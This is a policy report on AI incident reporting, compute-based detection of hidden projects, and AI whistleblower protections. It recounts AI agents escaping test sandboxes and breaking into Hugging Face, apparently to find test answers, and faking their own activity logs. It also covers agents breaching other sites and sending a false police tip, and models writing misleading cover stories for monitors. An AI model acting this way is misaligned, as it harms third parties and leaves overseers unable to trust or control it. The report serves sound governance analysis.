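No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's rules.

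### The attack on Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability internally. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure their full ability. They escaped their isolated environment, compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. They appear to have been looking for the test answers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

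Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward a few days later, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody had reported damage close to $1 billion, so the first three parts of the definition did not apply.

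The fourth part is harder to judge. The act excludes only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, though KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. They published their findings about two weeks after Snow's statement. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not explain.

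Snow's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general rule, but less convincing as a reason to exclude an attack that an AI company's own models carried out without instructions.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is debatable, though, whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the hack at all. Europe's broader definition, or at least the Commission's broad reading of it, gave a regulator grounds to investigate, but the public did not learn of the hack that way.

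### How the other cases came out

Hugging Face was the best-known victim. Mission Local, Fischer and Presta, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, described several more cases.

| What happened | How it came out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox a month after discovering it |
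| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August | Anthropic reported it to the government and disclosed it in October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

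Anthropic and Meta also disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. None of these cases became public because of an American reporting law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research group, similarly concluded that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached.

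Nobody knows how many incidents stayed hidden. Victims can only report intrusions they notice, and Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to notice one. The Philadelphia police had a false tip for about two months before Anthropic found out what its model had done. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped the police, because almost all of the delay came before discovery.

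Voluntary disclosure produced a lot of information. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and Anthropic published a detailed report on its own breakouts. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode said this left open "what OpenAI knew and when".

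Voluntary disclosure can also come late, as it did in the Australian case. OpenAI waited until its internal investigation was complete, and later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. SB 53 sensibly lets a company file a short report and correct it afterwards, but this helps only with incidents that the law's definition covers.

### What Wiener said, and what changed

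In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He said he had worked with Newsom to write a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. By September he was blunter, telling Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the attack and that critics had been wrong to call its concerns science fiction.

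The critics do look wrong to have called these risks science fiction. It is harder to know what SB 1047 would have achieved. Its annual audits might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, or missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did.

Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois disclosure laws also asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact of their own. Their statement, reported in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), repeated the early argument about time, saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

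Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

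This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the visa applications or the false police tip, since neither seems to have involved breaking through security or exposing secrets. It would also leave out cases where a model escaped its restrictions but stayed inside its developer's network, which may be the cases a government most needs to hear about.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. On 18 September, Newsom issued California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until 16 November to advise on several changes to the state's AI safety laws. One was a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones.

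According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting recommendations would have the state expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would matter most, because the Office of Emergency Services cannot now order a company to stop, whatever its reports contain. The governor's office released these proposals on 18 November, and SB 53's definition had not changed by the end of that month.

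The federal government moved faster, but its guidance is voluntary. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published guidance on what they call a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The term covers an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's measures to limit it or keep it under human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an attacker manipulating the agent. Hoefer points out that the visa applications seem to fit this definition well.

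### How wide should the definition be?

The practical case for a narrow definition is that officials can read only so many reports. Models constantly break rules in small ways. If a company had to report every flag from an exercise like OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, officials would struggle to find the few that mattered.

Legal risk is the other reason. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. If companies have to report every close call, their lawyers may make the reports as vague as possible, or discourage staff from investigating thoroughly enough to find anything reportable.

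This second argument is weaker than it looks, because voluntary disclosure carries much the same risk. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack although California law did not require it to, and Bonta still announced an investigation into the attack. The risk comes from how the state and the courts can use a report, and lawmakers can change that without narrowing the definition. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. It is difficult to do this without also protecting companies from the consequences of any negligence they report.

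The main argument for a wide definition of a reportable incident is that it would include near misses. NIST's guidance describes a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A collection of near misses can show which safeguards keep almost failing, a pattern that a single accident doesn't reveal. If the definition covers only deaths, officials get their first report of a danger after it has killed someone.

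GovAI would include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious incidents, rules requiring companies to keep certain data, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which stopped an attack days before OpenAI realised its own agents were behind it.

Even that regime would miss some dangers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier. Developers may also never learn what a model does once people run it on their own computers.

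A large number of near misses would be a reason to keep most reports confidential, but a state could still require a company to announce promptly that its AI had broken into someone else's systems. California already requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. A company in Hugging Face's position may therefore have to tell the public that an intruder took its customers' data, while the company whose AI broke in has no such duty.

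## Can reporting on computing power reveal a secret project?

Incident rules apply to companies that a government already knows about. Goertzel and Pitt thought in 2012 that nobody could monitor AGI projects once the technology was clearly close. Hibbard argued in 2016 that early human-level AI would need too much computing to stay hidden. Ten years of data centre building partly test that claim.

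### Why computing is easier to see than research

A researcher with a new idea needs little more than a laptop, but a large training run needs chips that very few factories can make and a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how governments could enforce a treaty on AI hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes beside them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because so few companies are involved, a regulator could count new AI chips as they left the factory and track them to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today.

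Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Outside researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain roughly a million chips at most, though the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

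Electricity use could also reveal a secret project. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), compare the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. The best hiding place might be a site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so they suggest sending inspectors to every smelter. They also expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

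### An illustrative training run

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they could do 10^20 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 35% of that, or 3.5 × 10^19.

- Reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) seconds, or about 33 days.
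- Reaching 10^25 operations takes a tenth as long, a little over three days.

Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and the rest of the site, which would bring the peak to roughly 180 to 210 MW. By comparison, 50 MW is enough to supply a small city like Albany, New York.

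The same arithmetic applies to smaller clusters. The times and power figures below are illustrative. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Chips | Power for the servers | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 days | 33 days | Very conspicuous |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 33 days | 11 months | Large cooling equipment, odd for a building this size |
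| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 11 months | 9 years | Cooling like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 9 years | 90 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Hibbard's claim looks plausible if dangerous AI needs 10^26 operations, because a cluster of 1,000 chips, small enough to pass for a supermarket, would take nine years to perform them. It looks weaker if dangerous AI needs only 10^25, which the same cluster could perform in under a year.

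The boundary between visible and invisible sites is around 10 MW, but the evidence is thin. The figure comes from one analysis, in which a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if their owners were concealing them.

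### Who has to report what

Governments have used computing thresholds to make developers report on themselves and to control who can buy chips. Only the reporting rules could reveal a secret project in a government's own country.

| Measure | Trigger | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster able to do 10^20 a second | Reports on developers and cluster owners | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
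| Commerce Department proposal (September 2024) | Nearly the same | Reports on developers and cluster owners, every quarter | Draft only |
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Reports on developers | In force since August 2025 |
| US chip rule (November 2026) | Chips for a data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries | Controls sales, with some reporting by exporters | In force since 19 November 2026 |

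President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) came closest to testing Hibbard's idea. Developers had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training, who held the finished weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was only 10^23 operations.

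Separately, anyone who acquired a large cluster had to report its location and computing power, whatever they meant to do with it. The cluster in the example above is exactly at the reporting threshold. The cluster report was valuable because an official could check it against a building and an electricity bill, whereas a report on a training run depends much more on the developer's honesty.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

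In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have filed a notice listing any large training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

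The most useful feature was that officials would have heard about a training run before it started, but companies change their plans. If a company filed on 15 April and then decided to start the illustrative 33-day run on 20 April, the run would finish around 23 May, more than seven weeks before the company's next notice was due on 15 July. Officials would be less likely to miss a new cluster this way, because companies usually need longer than the three months between notices to build one.

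The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms. At least as of 2024, this supports Hibbard's guess that only a few institutions would have the computing power.

The public would not have seen these reports, because the law behind them, the Defense Production Act, keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Besides assessing safety, the department wanted to know whether the defence industry would be able to use these models and whether the government should "stimulate development" of them.

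The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure, but only to decide which companies its other duties cover. It doesn't require anyone to report a cluster or a planned training run.

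The EU's duty is narrower and still in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The illustrative run passes that point on its fourth day, so the notice would be due by about day 18 at the latest, when the run is roughly half done. In practice, a company knows the size of a run long before it starts, so the actual deadline should be earlier. But the duty would generally not apply to a model that an American company trained only for its own staff in America.

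### A rule about customers

The American chip rule of November 2026 addresses a different kind of concealment, in which Chinese companies that cannot import the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

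"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chips in the example score 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 each, so about 750 of them reach the limit. A cluster that size draws around 1 MW, far too little for satellites to pick out, so the government has to rely on chip sellers and data centres to find out who their customers are.

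The rule counts linked data centres together. It also applies when a site takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet a reporting requirement.

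These controls do give the American government some information. An earlier chip rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made licence applicants list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, along with users whose parent companies are based there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the government cannot know how China is using its computing power. But an American company training a model in Texas does not have to report anything under these provisions.

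### What anyone can see without a law

Private researchers have filled some of the gap. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 large AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power, at 1.037 gigawatts, was in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) runs in Memphis, had the most computing power, equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips. On the assumptions used above, Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 operations in three days if the whole site worked on one model.

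Epoch AI finds sites through news stories, company announcements and satellite images. Its researchers once read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

Outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate roughly how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power the chips use. Because diesel generators pollute the air, a company in the United States normally needs a local permit for them, and the application often gives their number and size. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers also provide evidence.

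These estimates are good but far from exact:

- At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document stated.
- At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building. Epoch AI settled on 147.
- At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the first estimate was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

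Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between roughly 70 and 140 MW. Turning megawatts into computing adds more uncertainty, because the researchers often have to infer a site's chips from what its owner is known to buy. This matters because sites differ in efficiency. Colossus 2, for example, gets about 50% more computing per megawatt than New Carlisle.

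The list is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, and a list of the biggest sites is of little use for finding projects that are trying to stay small.

The method works even where American and European reporting rules don't apply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. The researchers judged that one building was running in June 2025 because satellite images showed the coloured smears that spinning fans leave. They concluded the same about another in May 2026, partly because cars were parked outside. By August they estimated the site at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, close to the size of the illustrative cluster.

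Outsiders usually get plenty of notice, too. Even the largest sites, which companies build extraordinarily fast, can take most of two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model of the industry to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a cloud provider's rivals may know more about its building plans than its neighbours do.

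### How a project could still stay hidden

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for Hibbard's claim, because they keep lowering the amount of computing a dangerous project would need. Proposed treaties already differ widely on how much computing is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several, two of which would ban training above 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues would ban it above 10^24 and start monitoring at 16 H100s. Under illustrative assumptions, 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 in 33 days, in an ordinary-looking building. If 10^24 is the right threshold, a dangerous project could already be small enough to hide.

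Better chips make a secret project easier to hide because the same computing power fits into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect improvements in training over slow connections, which would let developers use scattered machines and perhaps ordinary consumer graphics cards. Goertzel hopes to do something similar with his own system.

Developers could already avoid part of Biden's order by splitting the work between sites. The order counted machines as a cluster only if they were in a single data centre, so two linked sites with 60,000 chips each would both have fallen below the threshold. A developer would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations, but there would have been no list of sites to check the report against. The Commerce Department's draft dropped the single-site condition and counted any machines joined by links faster than 300 gigabits a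 second, so sites joined by slower links would still have been counted separately.

The department's draft, like SB 53, counted fine-tuning as training but left out the computing a model uses when it runs. The old order's reports on computing clusters avoided this gap because they covered the hardware regardless of its use.

Reporting on computing power could miss a takeoff driven by better algorithms. If a company's models began finding such algorithms on their own, the company would get more capability from the same chips in the same building, possibly without using more electricity. Satellite images would show no change, and if no single training run passed a reporting threshold, the company might have nothing to report.

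Deliberate concealment is less of a worry for the biggest projects, but it is possible. Cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady supply of power, so steady power use alone is weak evidence of an AI project. American officials have counted 137 of these mines, some using up to 500 MW. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, which would run the illustrative cluster without drawing on the grid. Only a government could realistically do this. Governments can also refuse to share electricity records or to let foreign aircraft fly over a site, though they can do little to stop satellites from observing it.

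A private company can most easily hide a project inside a data centre that everyone knows about. Companies use the same buildings to run experiments, train new models and answer customers' questions. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is renting a site or how much of it they use, because the contracts are secret. Outsiders can estimate the power supply at New Carlisle fairly well, but they could not have learned about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 from photographs of the site.

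Hibbard was therefore mostly right about the computers. The secret projects he worried about can exist even when their computers are in plain view, and discovering one would take someone who knows what the computers are being used for.

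## Can employees report what companies leave out?

A company's employees know what its computers are doing. They can use models that nobody outside has seen, read raw test results before a colleague condenses them for a system card, and hear executives argue about a release. They can also tell when a published document leaves something out, which outsiders can rarely do.

In November 2026 Axios talked to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Anthropic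 replied that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

SB 53 would not have made this disagreement public, because a company's summary of its risk assessments need not mention that many of its researchers reject the conclusion. Mills did not name the sources, so readers cannot tell how senior they are or how many colleagues disagree with them. Sources might be willing to give their names if they could speak without losing their jobs.

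### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

American law mostly protects private-sector employees when they report that their employer has broken the law. This covers an employee who reports a factory for secretly dumping chemicals, because a rule forbids it. An employee who thinks a new model could deceive its monitors usually has no such rule to cite.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over the matter. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, identifies two groups who are worse off in California than in New York because this law does not cover them: contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangers,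 and employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) applies these rules to the attack on Hugging Face. It concludes that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee for warning a government body beforehand that the model could break out of its test environment.

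The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its employees can probably use this law if they think the company has misled investors about a danger, but they would have to present a safety problem as a financial one.

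### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI's paperwork showed how a company can keep former staff quiet without suing anyone. Employees received much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earned, or "vested", over several years. When they left, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and threatened to take back their vested equity if they refused. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so former staff also depended on the company for chances to sell.

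Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he was risking nearly $2 million.

Vox reported on the agreements in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been there. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

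The threat worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Outsiders cannot tell how many people signed and said nothing. A law against retaliation would have done little for them, because OpenAI had not retaliated against anyone. OpenAI changed course because journalists obtained the documents.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

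1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
2. Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the right expertise.
3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly so long as they protect trade secrets.
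4. Companies should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and might be wrong. Confidential information about a dangerous model could also help someone misuse it. The signers partly addressed these concerns by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

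In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements with staff were illegal. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The complaint therefore had a firm legal basis, but it concerned employees' right to discuss securities with the SEC, which has no particular responsibility for dangerous AI.

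### Who can report under SB 53, and what

SB 53 added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The chapter gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a narrow reading might include only part of the safety team, while a broad one could include anyone who works on information security, because the chapter counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide how broadly the definition applies.

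A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee can also report that the company has violated SB 53's disclosure rules. In either case, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the claim but does not have to be right.

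SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk applies to a frontier developer's "foundation models", while the other rules apply only to frontier models. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model for which the company does not have to write a transparency report.

All other employees rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. That protection became more useful in 2026, because SB 53 created new legal obligations. If a company publishes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident or ignores its own framework, any employee can report that as a violation. LawAI considers this the act's major success.

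The table shows how this would apply to three invented cases, assuming that the person reports to the attorney general.

| What the person knows | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company published a false account of a test for help with biological weapons | Protected | Protected, because the false statement breaks the law | Probably not protected |
| An unreleased model could help someone kill thousands, and the company has broken no rule | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
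| A model's medical advice could kill 20 people, and the company has broken no rule | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In the second case, an engineer who trains the model may understand its abilities better than anyone on the safety team, but the engineer's best option is to persuade a covered colleague to make the report.

An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to their company, because that depends on training compute, which companies often keep secret. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the act.

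### Where a report goes

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The act also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. However, an employee can report a violation of the law there under the older rules.

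Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses, so board members cannot easily claim later that they were not told.

An employee needs only "good faith" to use the reporting channel, but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the act if the company identified and fired them. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who made a report. If only a few dozen people may use the channel and only three of them knew about a particular test, the company could quickly identify the person who reported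 it.

SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not explain what that involves. A company's own lawyers could run it, and their duty is to the company. Staff also have to trust the people who receive their reports, who would include their executives. Several employees of frontier AI companies told Mills that their executives had become out of touch with how severe the safety risks were.

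A report to the attorney general reaches someone independent, but he may not be able to do much with it. He can sue a company that has broken SB 53, but LawAI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has built something dangerous without violating it, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for such risks. He can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies, after considering the risk to the company's trade secrets.

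### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who thinks the company has punished them for a report can sue. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then meet a considerably higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

The judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether allowing the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Companies must also tell covered employees about these rights, either with notices at work or in writing every year.

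The official penalty is much weaker. California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. Kokotajlo had nearly 200 times the maximum fine at stake. A lawsuit for damages would worry a company more, but the employee has to be willing to sue.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, which is why the burden of proof matters. SB 53 might not have helped her prove retaliation, because concerns about child safety would rarely meet its definition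 of catastrophic risk. She would have needed to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

### The late amendments

SB 53 was once mainly about whistleblowers. In March 2025 its title in the California Legislature was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and the July version would still have protected contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that late amendments then narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Winshell also reported that Wiener, the bill's sponsor, could not recall key details of the changes.

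Wiener's broader answer was that he had written a bill Newsom would sign. That explains why he accepted a compromise, but not why the compromise had to leave out contractors, since protecting them would have burdened companies very little. A better reason for limiting the protection to safety staff is that they are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed.

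Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* similarly criticized the definition of a covered employee, and complained that the act lacked a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. The complaint about remedies goes too far, because the act provides for injunctions, legal fees and a shifted burden of proof, in addition to any remedies under other state laws. "Illusion" is also too strong for the act as a whole, but it fits the case of a contractor or ordinary engineer who has heard that SB 53 protects AI whistleblowers and assumes they are covered.

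### The federal bill

The main proposal before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would close most of these gaps. 

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans (Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). Coons supported it on the grounds that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

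The bill differs from SB 53 in several ways:

- **People:** it covers every employee and independent contractor, including former ones, whatever their job.
- **Subject:** it covers any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. There is no minimum number of deaths. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, even if nobody has yet stolen anything.
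- **Recipients:** it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or the right people inside the company.
- **Contracts:** no agreement can waive these rights, and a company cannot force the employee into private arbitration first.

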